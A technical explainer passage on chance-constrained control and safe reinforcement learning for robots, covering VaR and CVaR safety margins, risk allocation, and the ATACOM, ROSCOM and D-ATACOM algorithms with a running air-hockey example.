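Other distributions have different factors, and heavier tails give higher values. Assa and colleagues list 2 for uniform errors, which are equally likely anywhere in a fixed range, and 2.72 for exponential ones. Real portfolios often have a factor above 2.5, so the Basel switch raised the capital they need. Measuring CVaR directly from recorded errors captures these differences, but computing it from μ and σ with the Gaussian formula gives the same factor whatever the shape of the error distribution.

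The Gaussian formula underestimates the CVaR of Robot B, which has rare overshoots of 50 cm. Robot B's X has a mean of −7.6 cm and a standard deviation of 11.8 cm, so the formula gives a 95% CVaR of 17 cm, while the actual value is 38 cm. The formula would give 17 cm for any robot with the same mean and standard deviation. Under the Gaussian assumption, CVaR therefore makes the robot more cautious but adds no information about the tail. Requiring 98% VaR would produce the same behaviour and make the permitted probability explicit.

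CVaR also has a counterpart that is a probability, called the buffered probability of exceedance. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) describes it as the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, whose average equals a given threshold. For the mallet 4 cm inside the edge, the probability of an overshoot is 2.3%, but the worst 5.8% of outcomes average exactly zero overshoot, so the buffered probability is 5.8%. Limiting the buffered probability to 5% is the same as requiring the 95% CVaR to be at most zero. With Gaussian noise, the buffered probability is again about 2.5 times the ordinary probability when violations are rare.

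Norton and colleagues also give closed formulas for the CVaR of about ten other common distributions. For exponential errors, for example, the CVaR is the VaR plus the mean. A fixed margin therefore requires an error distribution with a known shape, centre and spread, but the shape need not be Gaussian.

### Errors in several directions

A robot's state has many components, and their errors can be correlated. Suppose the state s is a Gaussian vector with mean s̄ and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each component, and the other entries measure how strongly two components vary together. A linear constraint aᵀs ≤ b requires a weighted sum of the components, with weights a, to be at most b.

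A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. Its mean is aᵀs̄ and its variance is aᵀΣa, so the five steps above apply again and give

aᵀs̄ − b ≤ −Φ⁻¹(η)√(aᵀΣa).

The square root is the standard deviation of the error in the only direction that affects this constraint. For two components, it is √(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂² + 2a₁a₂σ₁₂), where σ₁₂ is their covariance.

Suppose the mallet's position has a standard deviation of 2 cm across the table and 1 cm along it. For a side edge, a = (1, 0), the standard deviation is 2 cm and the 99% margin is still 4.7 cm. For a slanted barrier with a = (0.6, 0.8), the standard deviation is 1.44 cm if the two errors are independent, and the margin is 3.4 cm. If the errors have a covariance of 1.5 cm², they tend to move the mallet towards the barrier together, and the margin grows to 4.4 cm. With a covariance of −1.5 cm², they partly cancel, and the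 margin shrinks to 1.9 cm. Calculating the margin for the slanted barrier therefore requires the covariance as well as the two standard deviations.

The same formula works when noise comes from several independent sources. If the sensor error has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the edge's movement has one of 1.5 cm, the total standard deviation is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 cm and the 99% margin is 5.8 cm. Adding the two separate margins would give 8.1 cm, which is necessary only if the two errors are perfectly correlated.

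Most real limits are curved, and a curved function of a Gaussian vector is not Gaussian, so planners often replace the curve with a straight line. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation* (Nayak and Eskandarian, 2025) does this for a robot among pedestrians. Three neural networks each predict a mean and a variance for a pedestrian's future position, and the planner merges the predictions into one Gaussian. Its variance is the average of the three variances plus the variance of the three means, so the margin grows when the networks disagree. The planner takes *a* as the direction from the pedestrian to the robot and applies the margin along it. If a prediction had a standard deviation of 40 cm in the walking direction and 10 cm sideways, a robot ahead of the person would need a 99% margin of 93 cm, and a robot to the side would need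 23 cm. The straight line errs on the safe side here because a pedestrian modelled as a disc lies entirely behind a line that touches the disc, so a robot on the other side of the line cannot be in contact.

Plans that look further ahead need larger margins because disturbances accumulate. Suppose each step adds an independent error with a variance of 1 cm². After 25 steps the standard deviation is 5 cm and the 99% margin is 11.6 cm. After 100 steps the margin is 23.3 cm. Feedback stops this growth. If the controller removes half of the existing error at every step, the variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 cm² and the margin never exceeds 2.7 cm. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner for small aircraft and spacecraft that uses this kind of feedback and computes each step's margin from the covariance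 predicted for that step.

Feedback makes the commands random as well, because each correction depends on a random error. Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so the corrections have none either, but every motor has a maximum force. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg therefore put a chance constraint on the commands too. Ono and colleagues set aside part of the permitted risk for moments when a command exceeds what the motors can deliver, because the state is then no longer Gaussian and the margin formula no longer holds.

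### Limits on both sides

Some constraints require a quantity to stay at a value, not just below one. The mallet in air hockey must stay at the height of the table. Let c(s) now be its computed height above the correct value, with w as the error. Under Gaussian noise, the probability that c(s) + w is exactly zero is itself zero, so the engineer has to allow a tolerance δ:

P(|c(s) + w| ≤ δ) ≥ η.

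The probability on the left is Φ((δ − c(s) − μ)/σ) − Φ((−δ − c(s) − μ)/σ). It is largest when the robot aims for the middle, c(s) = −μ, and then equals 2Φ(δ/σ) − 1. Even the best-placed robot can therefore meet the requirement only if

δ ≥ σΦ⁻¹((1 + η)/2).

For a two-sided constraint, the smallest achievable tolerance is 1.96σ at 95% confidence and 2.58σ at 99%. These multipliers are larger than in the one-sided case because the allowed probability of violation has to cover both sides. No controller can achieve a smaller tolerance unless the noise is reduced. The air-hockey challenge allowed a deviation of 2 cm in height, so the height error must have a standard deviation of at most 1.02 cm for 95% confidence and 0.78 cm for 99%.

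If the tolerance is larger than the minimum, the robot can deviate somewhat from the middle. A simple way to compute how far is to give each side half the allowed probability. With δ = 5 cm, σ = 2 cm and a mean of zero, the 95% constraint then becomes |c(s)| ≤ 5 − 3.9 = 1.1 cm. This is stricter than necessary. An off-centre mallet has almost no chance of breaking the limit on the far side, so nearly the whole 5% can go to the near side. The exact formula allows deviations of up to 1.7 cm.

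Gu and colleagues state the requirement with a tolerance δ, but set δ to zero when they derive the bounds for the two sides. If the noise w has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm, the 95% bounds become c(s) < −3.9 cm and c(s) > 3.9 cm, and no state satisfies both. The values −3.9 and 3.9 cm are the edges of the band that contains c(s) + w in 95% of cases when c(s) is exactly zero.

### Many steps and many limits

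Each margin so far applies to one constraint at one time step. If a margin gives the mallet a 99% chance of staying inside the edge at each of the 500 steps of an air-hockey episode, and the errors are independent across steps, the chance of at least one crossing during the episode is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

Requiring all the limits to hold together with a given probability is a joint chance constraint. To check it exactly, an algorithm would have to integrate a probability distribution over hundreds of variables. Boole's inequality avoids this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

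P(V₁ or V₂ or … or V_N) ≤ P(V₁) + P(V₂) + … + P(V_N).

The right side of the inequality can be larger because a run with three violations counts once on the left and three times on the right. The inequality justifies the earlier division of a 1% allowance among the 500 steps of an episode, which gives each step a share of one in 50,000 and a VaR multiplier of 4.1. If there are several limits, each limit at each step gets its own share and margin, and the shares must add up to the total allowance.

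| What the 1% covers | Allowed probability for each check | VaR multiplier | Gaussian margin | Cantelli margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit at one step | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.7 cm | 19.9 cm |
| One limit at 500 steps | 1 in 50,000 | 4.11 | 8.2 cm | 4.5 m |
| 35 limits at 500 steps | 1 in 1,750,000 | 4.87 | 9.7 cm | 26 m |

The last row applies the running example's noise to all 35 inequalities of the air-hockey arm, although many of them concern joint angles, which sensors measure more precisely. From the first row to the last, the number of checks grows by a factor of 17,500, but the Gaussian margin barely doubles. This slow growth makes Boole's inequality practical for Gaussian noise, and it is due entirely to how fast the bell curve falls far from its centre. The Cantelli margin is derived without assuming this fast fall, and it soon becomes larger than any air-hockey table.

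How much caution Boole's inequality wastes depends on how the violations are related. Ono and colleagues work out the range.

- If no two violations can happen in the same run, the sum is exact and nothing is wasted.
- If the violations are independent, the waste is tiny. The true risk in the 500-step example is 0.995% instead of 1%.
- If a violation at one step always comes with a violation at every other, the true risk is only one in 50,000. The one-step margin of 4.7 cm would have been enough for the whole episode.

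They argue that most practical problems are near the favourable end, because a vehicle that hits one obstacle does not usually hit another, and a collision at one step does not usually mean collisions at others. This is plausible for a vehicle passing separate obstacles but less so for a robot arm that checks its limits every 20 milliseconds. A badly calibrated camera has the same offset at every step, and a mallet that is over the edge now will probably still be over it one step later. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. If the controller ran at 100 steps a second instead of 50, the same ten seconds of play would have 1,000 steps and the margin would rise from 8.2 to 8.5 cm, even if the mallet followed the same path.

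### Dividing the risk between limits

The shares do not have to be equal. Ono and colleagues explain this with a racing car that must finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A uniform margin keeps the car equally far from the wall everywhere, but a good driver would go close to the wall at the corner, where a tighter line saves time, and stay well away on the straight, where being close gains nothing. Choosing the shares this way is called risk allocation.

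Suppose the mallet needs to be near the edge for only 50 of the 500 steps and stays at least 12 cm inside for the rest. At 12 cm, or six standard deviations, the risk per step is about one in a billion, so the 450 distant steps use almost none of the 1% risk allowance. Each of the 50 close steps can therefore have a risk of one in 5,000, which lowers the margin from 8.2 to 7.1 cm. If only five steps are close to the edge, a margin of 5.8 cm is enough.

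Equal shares remain common because they keep the optimisation simple. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) and *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) both use them to plan trajectories under noise that need not be Gaussian. The first computes its margins from the mean and variance alone, so a small share requires a particularly large margin, as the Cantelli column shows. The same paper mentions that a two-step method could optimise the shares along with the controller.

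Quintero-Peña, Thomason and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions for Safe Motion Planning*, consider equal shares of the risk overly conservative for a robot arm. Their neural network predicts the distance between each link of the arm and each point that a depth camera has detected, as a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation. Each pair of link and point has its own share of the risk, and the optimiser chooses the shares together with the movement. The planner works through the path one waypoint at a time, subtracting the risk each waypoint uses from the total allowance. Each waypoint may use whatever remains, and the planner stops if it finds no safe movement within that remainder.

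The shares are easier to optimise when the feedback is fixed. The margin for a share γ is σΦ⁻¹(1 − γ). If σ is fixed, this is a convex function of γ for shares up to 50%, so an optimiser can choose the shares and a path through a convex region in a single convex problem. If the optimiser also chooses the feedback, σ varies too, so the margin becomes a product of two unknowns and the problem is no longer convex. According to Marques Barbosa and Löfberg, the usual remedy is to alternate between adjusting the shares with the feedback fixed and adjusting the feedback with the shares fixed, but this is not guaranteed to converge even to a local optimum. They instead compute a set of feedback rules in advance and let the optimiser pick one, and they replace the Gaussian quantile with a close approximation that fast solvers can handle.

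An optimiser that decides where to use the allowed risk of failure can also choose to fail on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that must complete its delivery with a certain probability while using as little battery as possible. The standard optimal policy abandons the delivery in some runs, which uses almost no battery, and takes a long, safe route in the others. This meets the joint constraint and keeps average battery use low, but it uses the risk allowance to avoid work instead of to cope with noise. The paper instead leaves battery use in failed runs out of the objective, so that the robot gains nothing by giving up.

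A fixed margin at every step prevents the arm from ignoring the table edge in a few runs, because the mallet's computed position has to stay inside the margin in every run.

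## Learning on a constraint manifold with a safety margin

A safety margin sets how far inside the edge the mallet must stay, but a learning algorithm also needs a way to keep it there while the policy tries random actions. ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", converts every action the policy can choose into a movement that stays within the limits, instead of checking each action and replacing the unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues used it when they moved the air-hockey arm's training from simulation to the real table. ROSCOM adds a VaR or CVaR margin to ATACOM, and D-ATACOM learns the constraint itself from experience.

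### How ATACOM turns a limit into safe directions

Suppose that the policy sets the mallet's speed directly and the mallet moves straight towards or away from the edge. ATACOM introduces a slack variable g, which cannot be negative, and replaces the inequality c(s) ≤ 0 with an equation:

c(s) + g = 0.

The slack is the mallet's remaining distance to the edge, so it is zero at the edge. Beyond the edge the equation has no solution, because g would have to be negative. The combinations of position and slack that solve the equation form the constraint manifold, which is a straight line in this example and a curved surface for a real arm.

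The mallet stays on the manifold as long as c(s) + g does not change. ATACOM lets the slack change at the rate βgv, where β is a positive constant and v is an artificial command. If u is the mallet's speed towards the edge, the condition is

u + βgv = 0.

This is one equation for two commands, so one direction of movement remains free, the tangent to the manifold. The policy chooses only a number a, the speed along this tangent, and the mallet then moves at

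u = aβg / √(1 + β²g²).

With β = 1 and distances in centimetres, a policy that asks for 10 cm/s towards the edge gets the following speeds.

| Distance inside the edge | Actual speed |
|---|---|
| 4 cm | 9.7 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 7.1 cm/s |
| 0.1 cm | 1.0 cm/s |
| 0 cm | 0 cm/s |

On a real table the mallet can also move parallel to the edge, and this limit does not slow it in that direction. The policy can therefore explore with any random action, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. Liu and colleagues used an arm with seven joints and 21 constraints, and each constraint has its own slack variable. The policy still outputs seven numbers, which a few matrix operations convert into joint speeds. An equality constraint gets no slack variable, so each one removes a direction of movement.

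A larger β interferes less with the policy but requires a faster controller. With β = 100, a mallet 1 mm from the edge would still move at almost 10 cm/s, and at 50 steps a second it would travel 2 mm before the next correction. Liu and colleagues compared several settings in a simulated task with one fixed obstacle, with 25 training runs per setting. The robot never hit the obstacle during training, but under the most restrictive setting it moved so cautiously that it did not reach its target in time.

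The full controller adds two corrections to the tangential movement.

- A drift term cancels motion towards the limit that the policy did not cause, such as an approaching obstacle. It needs the obstacle's velocity, which is why the robot among moving obstacles collided more often when it had to estimate velocities from noisy positions.
- A contraction term pulls the robot back if it has left the manifold, at a speed proportional to the overshoot. If the mallet is 2 cm over the edge and the constant of proportionality λ is 10 per second, it moves back at 20 cm/s and slows down as the overshoot shrinks.

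Liu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts on the manifold stays there if the controller acts continuously, knows the robot's dynamics and always has a feasible command. If unknown pushes of limited size disturb the robot, the overshoot is limited too. In the example, pushes of up to 5 cm/s would cause an overshoot of at most 0.5 cm. The theorem does not cover Gaussian pushes because they can be arbitrarily large.

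Knowing the dynamics matters in practice. In a simulated air-hockey test, Liu and colleagues gave the controller a wrong top speed for the arm. When the assumed speed was 10 to 50% too high, the controller issued commands that the arm could not follow, and violations increased. When it was too low, the arm generally broke its limits less often but hit the puck more slowly. If the robot controls acceleration, the constraint must also include speed, because a fast mallet cannot stop at once. For example, the constraint could allow at most 40 cm/s towards the edge at a distance of 4 cm and 10 cm/s at 1 cm.

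All these calculations use the position the arm computes. If the sensor places the mallet 2 cm further inside than it really is, ATACOM lets the real mallet go 2 cm over the edge, and the contraction term does not correct this.

### ROSCOM moves the surface inwards

Gu and colleagues address this error by building the safety margin into the equation of the manifold. Their algorithm, ROSCOM, searches for a "robust safe policy on a stochastic constraint manifold". For noise with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the VaR version of the equation is

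c(s) + μ + σΦ⁻¹(η) + g = 0.

The CVaR version replaces Φ⁻¹(η) with φ(Φ⁻¹(η))/(1 − η). At each step, ROSCOM computes the margins and finds the tangent directions of the shifted surface. The policy then chooses an action, ROSCOM converts it with ATACOM's controller, and the robot carries out the result. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the reward.

In the running example at 99% confidence, the slack is now the mallet's distance to a line 4.7 cm inside the edge. A mallet 5.7 cm inside the edge has a slack of 1 cm, so it gets 7.1 cm/s of the 10 cm/s the policy requests.

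In the noise model, each constraint has an independent Gaussian error. Gu and colleagues suggest learning these errors from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a mean and a variance at each point, but their experiments use a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. A fixed margin moves the surface without changing its tangent directions. ROSCOM with fixed noise is therefore ATACOM with the limit moved inwards, and VaR or CVaR determines only the distance.

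ROSCOM treats an equality constraint, such as the height of the mallet above the table, as two equations without slack variables, one for each side. With the 2 cm standard deviation and 95% confidence of the earlier example, the equations are c(s) = −3.9 and c(s) = 3.9, which contradict each other. The controller still produces a command because it uses a pseudo-inverse, a matrix operation that finds the best compromise between conflicting equations. Here the compromise is c(s) = 0, so the margins cancel and the contraction term pulls the mallet to the height set by the original constraint. If the code follows the printed equations, ROSCOM handles an equality constraint exactly as ATACOM does, and the noise has no effect.

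If the tolerance δ is above the 99% minimum of 2.58σ, an engineer could instead replace the equality with two inequalities, c(s) + μ ≤ δ − 2.58σ and −c(s) − μ ≤ δ − 2.58σ, each with its own slack variable. The mallet could then move freely within a band around the correct height.

### The ROSCOM experiments

Gu and colleagues tested ROSCOM on two simulated tasks, with the required probability set to 99%. In the first, a robot had to follow a circle of radius 1 to a goal without going below a horizontal line, while random errors shifted the circle and the line. In the second, an air-hockey arm had to score without hitting the table, whose estimated height varied randomly. They trained ROSCOM and ATACOM with proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They also compared ROSCOM with constrained policy optimization (CPO) and its variant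 PCPO, which learn by trial and error to limit an expected cumulative cost.

Gu and colleagues report that ROSCOM had 50% better safety than ATACOM on air hockey, and 99% better safety than CPO and PCPO, with a higher reward than all three. They present the results as learning curves and do not give the number of training runs averaged. On the circle, ROSCOM also had a lower cost and a higher reward than ATACOM. They attribute the higher reward to the stability of the shifted surface, because without a margin the noise made ATACOM's policy oscillate.

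The comparison with CPO and PCPO is uneven. ROSCOM is given the constraints and the robot's dynamics from the start, and the other two algorithms are not. In the main air-hockey comparison, CPO and PCPO had a cost limit of 25, and their plotted costs did not rise much above 15. They met the limit, and their objective did not reward a lower cost. Gu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a limit of 5, and ROSCOM again had a much lower cost and a much higher reward.

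The 50% improvement over ATACOM is the more relevant result, but it compares a robot with a margin to one without. A comparison with ATACOM using a hand-chosen margin would have shown whether the risk measure itself makes a difference. The curves also don't separate the VaR version from the CVaR version. Under Gaussian noise at 99%, the margin is 2.33σ for VaR and 2.67σ for CVaR, so the difference would probably have been small.

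The tests used zero-mean Gaussian noise, as the margin formula assumes, with the same standard deviation that was given to the formula. The experiments therefore show that a correctly calculated margin helps, but not what happens if σ is too small or the errors have heavier tails. They also report the average cost, but checking that the noisy limit holds with 99% probability, as the constraint requires, would require the share of steps that violate it.

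The noise level is unclear. The drawing of the circle's safety bounds uses a standard deviation of 0.05, but the settings for both tasks list 0.5. If the air-hockey value is in metres, as the puck's height is, a 99% VaR margin would keep the mallet 1.16 m above the table, where it could not touch a puck 1.5 cm high. The circle results fit neither value. A robot that followed the original circle perfectly would be on average 0.04 away from the randomly shifted circle with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.4 away with 0.5. The plotted costs lie between about 0.01 and 0.014, so either the noise was smaller than stated or the plotted cost leaves some of it out.

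Gu and colleagues left tests on a real robot to future work.

### D-ATACOM learns the constraint

ATACOM and ROSCOM both need a formula for c(s), and the formula has to account for which violations the robot can still avoid. For example, if a cart with limited force and a short rail is balancing a pole, there may be no command that keeps the pole within its maximum angle once it gets close to that angle. Günster and colleagues therefore replace the formula with a safety critic, a neural network that predicts future violations from the current state. They call this algorithm distributional ATACOM, or D-ATACOM.

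The critic predicts the discounted sum of future overshoots,

Z(s) = k(s₀) + γk(s₁) + γ²k(s₂) + …, with k(s) = max(c(s), 0) and s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives distant violations less weight. If γ is 0.99 and the mallet will overshoot by 2 cm for three steps, starting ten steps from now, Z is 5.4. If Z is certain to be zero, every future step is safe. Z is random because the policy, the environment and the noise are random, so the critic predicts a Gaussian distribution for it, with mean M(s) and standard deviation S(s). An earlier algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), used a critic of this kind to penalise risky policies.

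The critic learns from single steps. The sum from state s is the present overshoot k(s), written k below, plus γ times the sum from the next state s′, so Z(s) = k + γZ(s′). The mean and the variance follow in four steps.

1. Take the average of both sides: M(s) = k + γE[M(s′)].
2. Square the equation for Z(s): Z(s)² = k² + 2γkZ(s′) + γ²Z(s′)².
3. Take the average again. The average of Z(s′) is E[M(s′)], and the average of its square is E[S(s′)² + M(s′)²].
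4. Subtract M(s)² to obtain the variance:

S(s)² = k² + 2γkE[M(s′)] + γ²E[S(s′)² + M(s′)²] − M(s)².

Inserting the first step for M(s) simplifies this to

S(s)² = γ²(E[S(s′)²] + Var[M(s′)]).

The variance comes from uncertainty about which state comes next and from the randomness that remains after that state. The present overshoot k does not add to the variance because the robot has already observed it. During training, the algorithm computes the mean and standard deviation from these recursions and adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to them.

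Günster and colleagues misprint the term 2γkE[M(s′)] in the variance formula, writing the variance S(s′)² in place of the mean M(s′). Suppose the present overshoot k is 2 cm, γ is 0.99, and the only possible next state has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. The correct formula gives a variance of 3.9, while the printed one gives −19.8, an impossible negative variance. In safe states k is zero, so both formulas give the same result.

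D-ATACOM then limits the CVaR of the predicted sum to a threshold δ:

M(s) + S(s)φ(Φ⁻¹(η))/(1 − η) ≤ δ.

Here the paper prints the symbol for the variance where the standard deviation belongs. The size of the resulting error depends on the units. At 90% confidence, a standard deviation of 2 cm should add 3.5 cm to the mean. In metres, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the variance is 0.0004, so the printed formula adds only 0.07 cm. The paper builds on Günster's (2024) master's thesis, *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which contains the same two formulas. Elsewhere the thesis takes the square root of the same symbol, which confirms that the symbol means the variance. The experiments depend on the code, which may be correct even though the formulas are not.

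The learned limit replaces c(s) in ATACOM's equation, and the robot's known dynamics supply the tangent directions. The surface moves as the critic changes during training, so the same policy output leads to different movements at different times. Günster and colleagues solve this by learning the expected reward of the movement the robot actually makes, which does not depend on the surface.

### A Gaussian for a sum that cannot be negative

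The sum of overshoots is never negative, but a Gaussian always gives some probability to negative values, even when the network keeps the mean and standard deviation positive. Suppose 95% of runs have no violation and 5% have a sum of 20. The mean is then 1 and the standard deviation is 4.4. A Gaussian with these values puts 41% of its probability below zero, and its 95% CVaR is 10, while the true value is 20. This case is typical of safe learning, because a good policy has many runs with a sum of exactly zero and a few bad ones.

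Günster and colleagues call the Gaussian assumption arbitrary and also try an implicit quantile network, which predicts the quantiles of the sum directly, without assuming a shape for its distribution. On a navigation task, the Gaussian critic did slightly better in both reward and safety. They suspect this was because they had tuned the settings for the Gaussian critic, which also predicted more uncertainty and so made the robot more careful.

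The shape of the tail matters less at the confidence levels used in the main experiments. Günster and colleagues tuned the "accepted risk", which corresponds to 1 − η, and chose 0.9 for two tasks and 0.5 for the third. CVaR then averages the worst 90% or 50% of outcomes, so the constraint is close to a limit on the average outcome. The multiplier on the standard deviation is about 0.2 or 0.8, compared with 2.06 at 95% confidence.

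The adaptive threshold weakens the effect of CVaR further. The network's mean is always above zero, so a threshold of zero would forbid every state. D-ATACOM instead adjusts δ after each episode until CVaR − δ roughly equals the observed discounted cost minus a budget that the engineer chooses. The condition CVaR ≤ δ then amounts to requiring that the observed cost stay within the budget. If the budget and the observed cost are both 1 and the CVaR is 4, δ settles near 4. If the engineer demands more confidence and the CVaR rises to 6, δ also rises to 6, and the robot may behave much as before.

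Günster and colleagues observed this effect. With a fixed δ on the navigation task, a lower accepted risk made the robot safer. With an adaptive δ on air hockey, the accepted risk mainly affected how boldly the robot explored at the start, and violations were similar at all risk levels. They also attribute this similarity to the task, in which the best policy gains little from going near the limits. A fixed δ that was too small delayed safe behaviour, because the robot explored so little that the critic learned slowly.

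### Results on three simulated tasks

Günster and colleagues compared D-ATACOM with WCSAC, three algorithms that penalise the expected cost, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which ignores safety. They searched for each algorithm's best settings, then trained it 25 times on each task. The chosen cost budgets were not always equal.

| Task | D-ATACOM's budget | Other algorithms' budget | Share of worst outcomes in D-ATACOM's CVaR |
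|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 40 | 5 | 90% |
| Navigation | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Air hockey | 1 | 0 | 90% |

In the cart-pole task, a cart had to carry an upright pole along a rail without letting it tilt by more than 90 degrees. D-ATACOM learned faster than the other safe algorithms, and its violations were small. SAC and one of the penalty algorithms earned more reward but largely ignored the angle limit. D-ATACOM needed the larger budget, because with a budget of 5 or less its policy balanced the pole at the starting point and never moved towards the goal. WCSAC still performed reasonably with budgets that small. Günster and colleagues argue that in safety-critical work it is better to fail by stopping.

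In the navigation task, a wheeled robot had to reach a target while a second robot drove around, swinging its arm and ignoring the first. The first robot could observe the position of the other's hand but not its joints, so the distance to the arm was partly unpredictable. D-ATACOM was the safest and most successful algorithm, and the only one that learned to move out of the way, sometimes by driving backwards. The other algorithms trade reward against a penalty, and Günster and colleagues think these algorithms got stuck because a detour lowers the reward.

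The air-hockey task used a three-joint arm. D-ATACOM was safer during training than the algorithms that penalise cost, but it learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward. When a puck started close to the edge of the table, D-ATACOM did not hit it properly, while the other algorithms hit it and broke the limits. The gap in reward narrowed once the evaluation left out these positions.

In the same task, ATACOM's results depended heavily on its constraint. With a hand-written constraint that took the arm's speed into account, ATACOM did slightly better than D-ATACOM, which was not given that constraint. When the constraint ignored speed, ATACOM violated the limits about as much as SAC.

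In another air-hockey test, Günster and colleagues added Gaussian disturbances and friction that the controller's model did not include. The reward fell as the disturbances grew, but safety stayed about the same because the critic had learned from the disturbed simulation. The critic can account for noise only if the noise is present during training.

D-ATACOM can also predict violations only if it has seen some, so it begins with a short phase of unprotected exploration in which the robot has to enter unsafe states. Günster and colleagues therefore consider training on a real robot difficult and propose training in a realistic simulator first. With ATACOM, the robot does not have to visit unsafe states because engineers write the constraints by hand, so Liu and colleagues could continue training on the real arm after a first phase in simulation. D-ATACOM also cannot yet handle the full air-hockey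 task with seven joints and an equality constraint on the mallet's height.

### Restricting only movements towards the limit

ATACOM slows a mallet near the edge whether it is moving toward the edge or away from it. In the example above, a mallet 1 mm inside the edge moves at only 1 cm/s when the policy requests 10 cm/s in either direction. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction on retreating with a version called ATACOM-DC. It first cancels the drift, then computes whether the chosen action would increase or decrease each c(s). It ignores every constraint that the action would move away from, so the mallet can retreat at the full 10 cm/s.

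In simulated air-hockey and drone tasks with 15 training runs each, ATACOM-DC learned faster than ATACOM. Its violations were generally lower or similar, except in the first phase of training, when the robot moved more freely. On the seven-joint arm, the policy hit the puck faster and scored more often. The higher speed may cause small violations because the controller's model leaves out the motors' torques.

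Magliano and colleagues did not test ATACOM-DC with ROSCOM's margins, although the two should combine easily because a fixed margin only moves the limit. They did apply ATACOM-DC's directional rule to D-ATACOM. On an air-hockey arm with speed control, the rule made learning faster at a similar level of safety. On an arm with acceleration control, where the mallet needs time to brake, it brought no clear improvement. The best results on the speed-controlled arm came from a simpler version that learned the constraint function and its uncertainty directly, without a critic to predict future violations. This version also kept δ fixed and skipped the unprotected exploration at the start. It was faster and safer than the version with the critic, but it relies on the arm being able to change its speed at once.

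## Limiting the risk of a whole run during training

A safety margin limits where the mallet may be at each step. Many learning algorithms instead limit the total cost C of a run, for example the number of steps that the mallet spends beyond the edge. C varies between runs because of the noise, the puck's starting position and the random choices of the policy. The usual constraint keeps the average of C within a budget d. VaR and CVaR give stricter limits:

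VaR_η(C) ≤ d, or equally P(C > d) ≤ p,

CVaR_η(C) ≤ d.

Neither constraint becomes a fixed margin here, because the distribution of C depends on the policy and changes with every update. The algorithm has to estimate the risk from runs of the current policy and then change the policy to reduce it.

### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a price on risk. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise

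average reward − λ(CVaR_η(C) − d).

The algorithm raises the multiplier λ while the CVaR is above the limit d and lowers it, though never below zero, while the CVaR is under d. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula replaces the CVaR with z + E[(C − z)₊]/p, so the algorithm adjusts the policy, the threshold z and λ together.

Suppose the arm has completed 100 runs and the confidence level is 95%. The budget is 25, z is currently 25 and λ is 0.5. The five worst runs have costs of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the others have costs of 10 or less. One update then has four steps.

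1. Estimate the risk. Four runs exceed z, by 5, 15, 25 and 35, so the average excess over all 100 runs is 0.8. The estimate is 25 + 0.8/0.05 = 41, close to the batch's exact CVaR of 40.
2. Update the policy. Each run's reward loses λ(C − z)₊/p, which is 50 for the run that cost 30 and 350 for the run that cost 60. The algorithm makes the actions in these runs less likely. The other 96 runs receive no penalty.
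3. Adjust z. Only 4% of runs lie above z, less than the 5% tail, so z moves down slightly.
4. Adjust λ. The estimate is 16 above the budget. With a step size of 0.01, λ rises from 0.5 to 0.66.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues developed this approach in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2017) for both chance constraints and CVaR. WCSAC (2021) computes the CVaR from a Gaussian critic like D-ATACOM's, so it doesn't need to find the worst runs in each batch, but its estimate is only as accurate as the Gaussian assumption.

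Multipliers tend to oscillate. λ keeps rising while the risk is over budget, even if the policy is already improving, so it can end up much too high. The robot is then overcautious until λ falls. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) reduces this problem with a PID controller, which sets λ from the present excess, the accumulated excess and the latest change. It also caps λ at 50. The controller stops accumulating the excess while λ is at the cap, because otherwise λ would stay high long after the robot had become safe. Turning this feature off raised the average CVaR on all three tasks tested, but the results varied too much between training runs to establish the effect.

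The multiplier λ in BCPPO responds to the average cost rather than the tail. The algorithm trains five cost critics and adds a penalty where they disagree, but λ also multiplies this penalty, so the penalty disappears whenever λ is zero. In one task with a simulated four-legged robot, λ was positive in only 0.1% of the logged updates.

Hou and colleagues also counted the policies that met the budget on average but had a 95% CVaR above it. They found 18 among 175 policies trained with seven algorithms. They estimated each CVaR from only 20 runs, so it was the highest cost among those runs.

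### Training with a trust region

A trust region limits how far one update can change the policy. Algorithms measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the old and new policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. As long as the two policies are similar, an algorithm can use runs of the old one to predict the reward and risk of the new one. CPO uses this idea to limit the average cost, and each of its updates has four steps.

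1. Collect runs with the current policy.
2. Estimate how a small change in each policy parameter would affect the reward and the cost.
3. Within the trust region, choose the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within budget.
4. If no change in the region meets the budget, ignore the reward and reduce the cost as much as possible.

CPO solves each of these small problems afresh, so it has no multiplier that can build up over many updates.

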